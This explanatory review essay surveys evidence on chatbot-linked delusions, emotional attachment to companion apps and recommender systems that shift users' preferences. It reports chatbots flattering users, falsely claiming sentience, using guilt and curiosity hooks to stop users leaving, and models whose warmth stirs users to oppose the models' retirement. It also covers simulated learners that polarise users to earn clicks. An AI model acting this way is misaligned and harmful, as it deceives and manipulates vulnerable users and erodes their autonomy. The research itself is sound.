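Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose relatives said so. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers used a language model to check each message for 28 features. On a sample of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

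The delusions had fairly similar subjects. Nine logs involved new scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved AI sentience. Among other users, six performed rituals, four believed they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them.

Chatbots helped build these beliefs. More than 70% of their messages contained sycophancy, and 37.5% gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance. They often restated what the user had said, extended it a little, and said it was important. When one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

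Chatbots also presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and did so at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. One wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." After a user treated the chatbot as a person, the odds that it would claim sentience within the next three messages were 2.3 times as high as usual. Conversations tended to continue longer after such claims. The claims may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to elicit them.

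These logs are the best evidence of how spirals unfold, but they don't show how spirals differ from ordinary conversations. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group of healthy users. Some of their markers of sycophancy are also fairly harmless. For example, they count simple summaries of what the user said, which chatbots write for everybody.

GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and its successor GPT-5 for 12%. The GPT-5 chats were too few for a fair comparison, but they also contained sycophancy and delusional content.

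Tests of the models provide similar evidence. In earlier work that Moore and colleagues describe, chatbots in realistic therapy conversations sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. Another team found that models gave substantially different answers to moral dilemmas after ten rounds of discussion. A short test of a chatbot may therefore reveal little about how it behaves after hundreds of messages. These tests also can't measure how often a chatbot's agreement leads a person to develop a delusion.

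### How common it is

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so that is about 560,000 people. The figure covers anyone whose messages show such signs, whatever the cause. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide.

Alexander tried to count cases linked to chatbots. He asked readers of his blog to take a survey without telling them its subject, and 4,156 did. They reported 77 cases of AI psychosis among themselves, their families, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. He assumed that each respondent was reporting on about 150 people, or 623,400 in all, which gives roughly one case per 8,000 people. Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

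To check the method, he also asked how many of these people had an identical twin or were called Michael. Both estimates were close to the true rates. But respondents may be less likely to know about a friend's delusions than a friend's name, and they may disagree about what counts as AI psychosis.

Respondents described 60 of the cases clearly enough for Alexander to sort them.

| Condition of the person | Cases |
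|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic or bipolar disorder | 19 |
| Had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and became somewhat eccentric | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and became fully psychotic | 6 |

Only a tenth of the cases fit the story of a healthy person driven mad by a chatbot. Alexander puts the rate of such cases at 1 in 100,000 people a year. That rate rests on six cases, so chance could easily have halved or doubled it, and friends may not know about an earlier illness. He offers his estimates only as orders of magnitude.

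Medical records add a few documented cases but no reliable rate. Moore and colleagues cite a detailed case study by Pierre and colleagues of one person's delusions, and a search of psychiatrists' notes by Olsen and colleagues. The search found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have contributed to harming their mental health. Such a search will miss cases, because clinicians record chatbot use only if it comes up. It will also include people who were ill long before they used a chatbot.

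### Cause, trigger or coincidence

As press stories multiplied in mid-2025, some people on LessWrong suspected a moral panic. Some of ChatGPT's more than 100 million daily users would have had a first psychotic episode anyway. Journalists like stories about technology driving people mad, and therapists worried about their jobs and opponents of AI had reasons to spread them. People in a psychotic episode have also long built their delusions from whatever was around them, so a person who would once have found secret messages in the Bible may now find them in ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them.

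The normal rate of psychosis partly supports this objection. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 normally develop a psychotic disorder each year. If one in 25 of them were using a chatbot heavily when the illness began, coincidence alone would produce Alexander's rate of 1 in 100,000. But a real effect of that size would raise new cases by only about 4%, which hospital statistics could easily miss.

But unlike a Bible, a chatbot replies. Alexander compares the severe cases to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who lives with them and sees hardly anybody else. Separating the two usually cures the second person. A friend who heard a delusion would object or change the subject. With a chatbot, Alexander thinks, the user typically suggests the idea and the chatbot repeats it slightly more strongly, until both seem convinced.

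Alexander also explains how a chatbot could trigger an illness without being its only cause. In people prone to bipolar disorder, lack of sleep can start a manic episode, and mania makes it harder to sleep. Delusions might work similarly. Someone who becomes convinced of a world-changing discovery gets excited, stays up all night, thinks less clearly and becomes easier to convince of further claims. A chatbot, which is available all night, would only have to start this cycle.

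A chatbot might supply only the content of a delusion, worsen an existing illness, trigger an illness in someone vulnerable, or produce a false belief in a healthy person. The survey suggests that all four happen, and that healthy people who form a false belief this way rarely develop full psychosis. It can't show how many of the people who became ill would have done so anyway.

Researchers could get better evidence from health registers, which could show whether first episodes have risen fastest among the groups that use chatbots most. Clinicians could record whether delusions fade when patients stop using a chatbot and return when they start again. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted only a few days, which created an unplanned experiment. If sycophancy makes delusions worse, signs of them should have increased among users that week and decreased afterwards, but only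 OpenAI has the records to check. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised data on such cases with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which no harm followed.

### Scoring the warnings

| | Wei Dai | Commenter under the 2023 account | Yudkowsky | Davidad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Open: the known cases involve no attacker | Partly held up: the AI needs no goal, but how much it causes is unsettled | Partly held up: chatbots do play along with users' theories, but how much this causes is unsettled | Open: he pointed to emotional pull, which may keep people talking |
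| Form | Open: private delusions are not a war of ideas | Held up: people became convinced of weird things | Held up: a few cases look like clinical psychosis | None specified |
| Scale | Open: nothing so far comes near "all humans" | Partly held up: many thousands of people, if Alexander's looser estimate is about right | No number given | Failed so far: the comparison with a pandemic was far too strong |
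| Timing | No date given | Held up: it took about two years and somewhat better models | Held up: widespread reports followed in about six months | Partly held up: trouble came within months, but mostly from an older model |

Davidad's cut-off date would have protected few of the people in the chat logs. Most of those chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, so a person could have followed his advice exactly and kept using it. However, OpenAI continued to update the model after September.

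These successes should count for less because of selection bias. Of the four warnings, only Wei Dai's was on the list of main warnings, and people searched for the other three after the stories broke. Yudkowsky and davidad were also reacting to behaviour they had already seen among people they knew online, so they were reporting early signs as much as forecasting.

The logs also contain clear examples of chatbots locking in people's misconceptions, as Barnes forecast, sometimes for months. However, the logs cover only people chosen because something had gone wrong. Many of these users had become attached to the chatbot as well as to the belief, and some feared that an update would erase the particular "conscious" chatbot they knew.

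## Emotional attachment and dependence

People can become attached to a chatbot without believing anything false about it. Many users in the delusion logs were attached, but so are plenty of people who know what they are talking to and enjoy the conversation. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay and Barnes's 2021 scenario both suggest that companies competing for customers could encourage such attachment to the point of harm.

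### Attachment, heavy use and dependence

Attachment is an emotional bond that makes a person miss the chatbot when it is gone. Heavy use means spending many hours with it. Dependence is use that a person struggles to cut down and that crowds out the rest of life. A novelist may work with a chatbot for six hours a day and feel nothing when it goes offline, while a teenager who chats for ten minutes a night may be heartbroken if it disappears.

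A harder case is a 70-year-old widower who lives alone, talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening, and says it has made him less lonely. He is attached to it and uses it a lot, but to tell whether he is dependent, we would need to know whether he could cut down if he wanted to, and what he would otherwise do with the two hours. He has probably gained if the chatbot replaced television, but if he has stopped going to his chess club, he may feel less lonely now and still have fewer friends in a year.

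A person can benefit from an AI companion while being dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that found a group of companion users, called "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. Some users have mixed feelings about relying on AI. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else", though the chatbot may still have been the best option that person had.

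### Yudkowsky's argument about competing sellers

A superstimulus is a product that triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything the response evolved for. Yudkowsky's example in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* is a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food early humans could find. The tastes that led early humans to healthy food now lead people to candy. Sellers profit from making food tastier but have less reason to make it healthier, because buyers can't taste how healthy it is.

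Yudkowsky thought competition could push sellers to make games addictive enough to ruin their customers, even though a player who loses his job can't pay for his game. If making a game 5% more addictive wins half of a rival's customers, the rival has to respond. If two companies each make their game 5% more addictive every year, after ten years both games are 63% more addictive (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and neither company has gained on the other.

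He didn't think "just say no" was an adequate answer. Resisting temptation takes effort, and human willpower evolved to handle weaker temptations. He also doubted that governments would fix the problem, because regulators get more credit for preventing spectacular harms than mild, widespread ones.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people can avoid temptations they know are too strong for them, for example by working somewhere without candy machines. He said economic models keep finding this is good enough unless people underestimate their own weakness. Another commenter had never bought *World of Warcraft* for fear of addiction, which suggests that a game can lose customers by being too addictive. Someone replying to Hanson asked whether the number of deeply unhappy addicts wasn't good evidence that people do underestimate the problem.

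The closest the essay comes to discussing chatbots is its description of a novel in which humanity dies out because artificial children are cuter and more fun to raise than real ones. But the argument extends easily to companion chatbots, which are available all night and never need comforting in return.

### Barnes's forecasts for 2026 and 2031

Barnes made more specific forecasts in *Risks from AI persuasion*, with pessimistic, central and optimistic scenarios for five and ten years ahead. The five-year horizon falls in December 2026.

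| Forecast | Scenario | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all teenagers try a romantic chatbot | Pessimistic | 2026 |
| 30% of young single people have a companion they use regularly | Pessimistic | 2026 |
| A high proportion of single people over 75 use one, at their families' wish | Pessimistic | 2026 |
| Companies do research to keep users attached | Pessimistic | 2026 |
| Companions are free, and marketers pay to have them promote products | Pessimistic | 2026 |
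| Perhaps 5% of people use romantic chatbots, with some embarrassment | Optimistic | 2026 |
| Companies use companions to stir up sympathy against regulation | Pessimistic | 2031 |
| People discuss banning emotional guilt-tripping by chatbots, but no enforceable ban follows | Central | 2031 |

The pessimistic scenario was not her best guess, so its misses count for less than those of an ordinary forecast. It also partly described things that already existed. Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2014, reportedly had 2 to 3 million users on its "Virtual Lover" platform. The companion app Replika already made users feel guilty about leaving. Some users advised others to close the app when they weren't using it, because their Replika had said it suffered when left alone.

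### How many people use companions

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) is the best-known survey of American teenagers' use of AI companions. The organisation, which studies children's use of media, questioned 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* adds that 21% used one a few times a week and 13% daily.

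The 72% figure depends on a broad definition of companions. The survey described them as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which could include ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Robb, one of the survey's authors, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with general chatbots, though he thought the true number was still large.

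In a newer survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% used AI for any purpose, which puts a rough upper limit on how many have tried a romantic chatbot. The share is probably higher among teenagers alone, but it is hard to see how nearly all of them could have tried one. Barnes's figure looks too high even if it includes every kind of AI companion.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had used AI for company, socialising or emotional support during the previous year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT was the usual choice (68%), while 5% used AI designed for companionship.

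The survey doesn't give a separate figure for young single people, but it allows a rough estimate. The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each year of age. If weekly use follows the same pattern and the average adult is about 48, roughly 13% of 20-year-olds would use AI this way each week. Single people may do so more than others, but 30% would be much higher than this estimate.

Romance is also less central than Barnes expected. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app with millions of chatbot characters, and 59% of them were in a relationship with another person. When continuing users described their relationship with the chatbots a year later, 42% of the descriptions were "supportive companion" and less than 4% were romantic or intimate partner.

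People who do use companion apps can use them heavily. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of 20,000 queries a second for Character.AI, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, and an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

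Barnes expected companies to work on keeping users attached, and an obvious time to check for this is when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) did so on six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the human user. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion and then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and checked whether the companion's reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

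| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Shows advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average was 37.4% excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or said they would suffer alone. Others hinted at a secret or acted out grabbing the user's arm. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well, since Chai shows ads but had the lowest rate of the five apps besides Flourish.

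To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, participants stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. If the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Pleading was the least effective tactic, but people still stayed 42 seconds after the chatbot told them it existed only for them.

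Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In 75% of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving. Many people stayed polite, and one kept reassuring the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". The chatbot's replies fit the definition of manipulation because they exploited curiosity and good manners to delay people who had already decided to leave.

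A minute and a half does not amount to dependence, though. In another experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and complain about it, especially after needy or coercive messages. That supports Hanson's side of the argument, since customers who notice the pressure may go elsewhere. The secret-telling trick is harder for a market to correct because it drew little anger.

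### Experiments lasting weeks

Fang's team, from MIT and OpenAI, ran the best-known trial. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

In Fang and colleagues' month-long study, participants on average ended up slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes. People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end. But they chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to the longer chats.

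In the random comparisons, with time spent held equal, people who used either voice were less dependent than those who typed, even though the engaging voice was designed to be more emotional. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. So an ordinary assistant can also create dependence, and a more human-sounding one doesn't always create more.

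The trial found little sign of compulsion in most people. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required five, and didn't grow over the month. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Average dependence at the start was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the averages can't show the worst cases.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of a chatbot's friendliness. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They then added λ times this direction to the model's internal state. With λ at +1, the chatbot was extremely warm and claimed to have lived experiences; at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for four weeks of short conversations every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

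| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference |
| Loneliness and social connection after a month | No reliable difference |

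All scales run from 0 to 100. People got used to the warm versions and gradually came to like the cold ones more. But the warm versions still left them sadder at the end of a conversation and more eager to seek AI company. Addiction researchers consider a growing gap between wanting something and liking it a warning sign.

The researchers found this pattern, more wanting and less liking, in 23% of participants. That is less alarming than it sounds, because wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two were unrelated (0.68 × 0.41). The randomized comparison is better evidence, and it found one extra person with the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, there was one extra for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold version.

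The trial also gives some reason to doubt that chatbots will keep getting warmer indefinitely. Appeal and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5, and people liked the most extreme version less. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, and models have become steadily warmer since 2023. If these results apply to other chatbots, competition could push companies towards the level that produces the most attachment, but would give them little reason to go beyond it.

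Evidence from longer studies is weaker. Zhang's team contacted their 1,182 Character.AI users again after about a year, and 439 responded. People who used the chatbots more at that point spent less time with others in person, and less in-person contact was associated with lower well-being. The link is small. One standard deviation more use went with 0.17 less contact, and each unit of contact went with about 0.14 more well-being, so the heavier use corresponded to a drop in well-being of roughly 0.02 through reduced contact. Zhang and colleagues measured contact only in the second survey, so people may have chatted more because they already saw fewer friends.

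About a quarter of those who responded had stopped using the app, so evidently many people can give it up. The true share may be lower, because heavy users were less likely to answer the second survey. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

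### Evidence that companions help

AI companions can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In earlier work that De Freitas and colleagues describe, people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Such conversations reduced loneliness, mostly because people felt heard. Kirk's participants felt better right after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, but the advantage shrank over the month.

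Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, summarises an interview study of 18 Replika users who found their companions accepting and non-judgemental, and thought the relationship had improved their well-being. Kirk and colleagues also cite research in which companion use reduced suicidal thoughts. These accounts show that some users value companions for more than entertainment. They can't establish how often companions help, because people who seek out a companion because they feel better with it are a select group.

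The month-long trials contradict this evidence less than they may seem to. They recruited mostly ordinary adults, and Fang's participants began with moderate loneliness, about 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. A treatment for loneliness can't do much for people who aren't very lonely, so the widower might benefit even though the average participant didn't.

Surveys that find more loneliness among companion users have a similar problem, because lonely people have more reason to download a companion in the first place. A better study would recruit very lonely people, give some of them a companion and others a human befriending service or nothing, and follow everyone for a year. It should count visits and phone calls as well as ask how people feel. The trials so far don't show whether a week of relief leads to a year of better health or to a gradual withdrawal from other people.

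### When companies take a companion away

Some of the clearest evidence of attachment comes from people who lost an AI companion. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users reacted with grief and a sense of betrayal, some as if their companion had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes research on the shutdown of another app, Soulmate. Some users mourned the loss as a death, while others tried to "reincarnate" their companion on a different service.

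The same thing happened with a general assistant. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. It had rolled back an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Users protested the removal under #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

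Some users objected for reasons other than grief. Lai read 1,482 English posts from nine days that August and found emotional attachment in about 27% and reliance on the model for work in 13%. Some people had built a business around GPT-4o's style, and many objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users.

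OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by then. That could be about 800,000 people if the company was counting all of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, so the campaign continued for months after the first withdrawal.

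In Barnes's forecast about regulation, companies used companions that were "afraid of getting modified or shut down" to win public sympathy. The #keep4o campaign was similar in that people defended a model they cared about, but they were opposing the company's own product decision rather than a law. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the company or the model planning it.

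Kirk's trial suggests how such sympathy could grow. After a month with a warm chatbot, participants' belief that AI really is conscious was 5 points higher than after a month with a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect. Most people still thought AI wasn't conscious, but a company with millions of attached users might find them receptive to its objections if a government proposed switching its chatbots off.

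### Was attachment the aim of training?

With general assistants, attachment looks more like a by-product of training, which can encourage it without anyone intending to. Raters usually judge a short exchange, and a warm chatbot has its biggest advantage in the first session. Kirk and colleagues argue that training on such judgements will therefore favour warmth that people later tire of. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

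Later events fit Yudkowsky's argument fairly well. Users complained about losing GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a more appealing personality and controls for warmth. If a company makes its chatbot harder to get attached to, it risks losing customers who liked the attachment. But OpenAI's change was partly a way to give users more choice, and a warmer tone doesn't have to create dependence.

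Companies that make companion apps have a stronger motive, because their income depends on subscriptions, purchases and advertising, which all grow when people stay longer. But the farewell study can't show whether companies trained their apps to be clingy. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a possessive vampire may say "you're not going" because that suits the character. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies. Outsiders would need the apps' reward data and user test results to tell whether companies intended these replies or only tolerated them.

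### Scoring the warnings

| | Yudkowsky: competing superstimuli | Barnes: companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Partly held up: user demand pulled OpenAI back towards warmth, but appeal peaks at a moderate level | Partly held up: several apps pressure users to stay, but it is unclear whether companies trained them to |
| Form | No claim about chatbots | Partly held up: strong bonds formed, but often with general assistants, and romance is a small part of it |
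| Scale | No number given | Failed for nearly all teenagers; open for 30% of young single people, though probably too high |
| Timing | No date given | Held up for attachment by 2026; the forecast about regulation runs to 2031 |

Two of Barnes's smaller forecasts for 2026 remain unresolved. One concerns single people over 75, and the surveys of teenagers and adults provide little evidence about them. The other concerns companions that recommend products, such as a brand of shampoo, to users who trust them. Several companion apps carry advertisements, but that is different from a recommendation by the companion itself.

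Her separate 30% forecast for a "companion bot" also remains open. The bot had to bond with its users and sway their opinions as a partner would. In Kirk's trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot when the month ended, though they may have done so only out of politeness. The trial measured changes in people's beliefs about AI, whereas a partner can change a person's views on almost anything.

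## Changing what users want: wireheading and preference shift

If a company scores its chatbot on user satisfaction, training can raise the score by making the chatbot serve users better or by making it change what satisfies them. Alignment researchers first explored the second possibility in thought experiments about superintelligent machines. Later they built mathematical models of newsfeeds and chatbots, where a change in what users want would be much harder to notice.

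### Smiley faces and electrodes

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving superintelligent machines a built-in drive to make humans happy. They would learn to recognise happiness from smiles, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a machine able to do that could surely tell a smiley face from a happy person. But Yudkowsky thought that being able to tell them apart doesn't determine which one the machine will pursue. A million photographs of smiling people fit the goals "make people happy" and "make things that look like smiles" equally well.

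Nobody's mind changes in that story, but in Bostrom's version the machine acts on people directly. *Superintelligence* uses "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI achieves its stated goal in a way its makers never meant. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its makers rule out tampering with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make people happy implants electrodes in their pleasure centres, which is literally wireheading users.

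These stories look a little dated because today's chatbots understand what people mean. If someone asks one how to make their grandmother happy, it will suggest a visit rather than brain surgery. But a system can understand what people mean and still learn to do something else if training rewards that instead.

### Wei Dai's quieter version

Wei Dai's 2018 warning doesn't need a machine that misreads its goal. He started from two known weaknesses of machine learning. An image classifier can mislabel a picture after tiny, well-chosen changes to it, and most systems become unreliable in conditions unlike their training. He saw no reason why human values should be different, since people formed them in a narrow range of situations. An AI that sincerely tried to help could therefore damage its users' values in several ways:

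- It could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral judgement can't keep up.
- It could offer options that some part of human motivation can't resist, such as much stronger versions of addictive games.
- While searching for whatever a person likes most, it could find things that appeal only because the person's judgement breaks down there.
- When someone asks for help with a moral question, it could produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

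Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, thought the comparison with image classifiers was weaker than it seemed. He argued that people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth, and that such reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those where humans evolved. Wei Dai answered that reasoning and intuition can both be wrong in the same direction, and gave cults and conspiracy theories as examples. Shah agreed, on balance, that there probably are wrong arguments that people would find extremely persuasive. But he thought researchers who improve safety step by step, as AI improves, could leave this problem for later.

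Christiano also accepted the basic claim, and said that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. He thought the solutions would look quite different from those for image classifiers, and that he personally could do more good by working on AI that tries to do what its user wants. So the three mostly disagreed about priorities. Wei Dai complained that he had raised the problem with other safety researchers before and had mostly got no response.

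### Russell's claim about newsfeeds

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, applied a similar idea to technology that billions of people already used. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that a newsfeed designed to maximise clicks can change users so that their clicks are easier to predict, as well as find what they already like. Because people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he thought such systems would push people towards extremes.

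This is a claim about how a feed learns, so researchers could write it down as mathematics and test it in simulations. In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. Usually the rule for the reward stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change with the user. They write θ for the user's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. If *a* is the content a feed shows and *R* the chance of a click, a feed that plans over *H* steps maximises

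*R*(θ₁, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₂, *a*₂) + … + *R*(θ*ₕ*, *aₕ*), with *h* = *H*

Each click depends on who the user has become by that step. The feed can increase the total by showing content that suits the user's current θ, or content that changes θ so that the user clicks more later. Clicks gained either way count equally.

The feed doesn't need to represent θ. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because they care about politics and the other because their friends are in the photographs. The feed has identical records for both. Through trial and error, it can still find that certain sequences of content lead to more clicks later, even if it has no concept of an opinion.

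### A ten-step example

A hypothetical user likes gardening videos and clicks on 60% of those her feed shows her. If the feed showed her angry political videos instead, she would click on only 30% of them for the first three steps. By then she would have become absorbed in politics, and she would click on 90% from the fourth step onwards.

Over ten steps, gardening gets 10 × 0.6 = 6 clicks on average, and politics gets 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.2. A feed that plans ten steps ahead will therefore show her politics and change her interests. A feed that considers only one step at a time will stick to gardening, because 0.6 is higher than 0.3.

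| Steps the feed plans for | Clicks from gardening | Clicks from politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 25.2 |

Engineers often have a system discount later rewards instead of ignoring all rewards after a fixed point. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before and the series never ends, politics earns the higher discounted reward when 0.3 + 0.6γ³ is greater than 0.6, which means γ is above about 0.79.

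Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple case, in which the user can change in one way and can't change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a feed that plans far enough ahead will always earn the most reward by making the change. Any reward lost while making the change doesn't matter, because its effect on the average shrinks to nothing over enough steps.

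Kasirzadeh and Evans let a learning program look for such a plan by itself. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each one a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for a right-wing one.

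With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of its recommendations learning what they liked. It spent much of the second quarter showing them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which polarised them. It then went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more. It exploited the same effect with right-wing users, but not with the centrist. The experiment shows that a simple learner can find and use such an effect, but it doesn't show that real readers respond this way, because the researchers had built polarisation into the simulated users.

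### Why planning only one step ahead isn't enough

Carroll and colleagues point out that optimizing a feed only for the next click, the easy remedy the example seems to offer, can also do damage. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the feed less later, so a system that ignores the future will keep serving it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

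A program trained only for immediate reward can still learn to act for future reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Points for defecting now | Points for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

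Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round. But a program that always defects gets −0.5 every round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Programs trained only on the current round should defect, and with ordinary training nearly all of them did.

The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Although each program still learned only from its current round, large groups often ended up cooperating. Programs that happened to cooperate had earned more by the time they were compared, so they survived. In a simulated news service, the same selection process made the recommender more accurate and made readers' interests change faster and further.

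This probably matters outside simulations, because companies also select among versions of their systems. If a company runs several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks, it may pick a version that changed what its users want, even if every version was built to predict only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. That mostly worked in the game but not in the news service.

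### Evidence from real newsfeeds

These simulations do not show how often real feeds change what people want. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

Academics working with Meta ran the best-known experiments, on Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 American election and published the results in 2023. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources on Facebook by about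 a third and also found no measurable change in attitudes.

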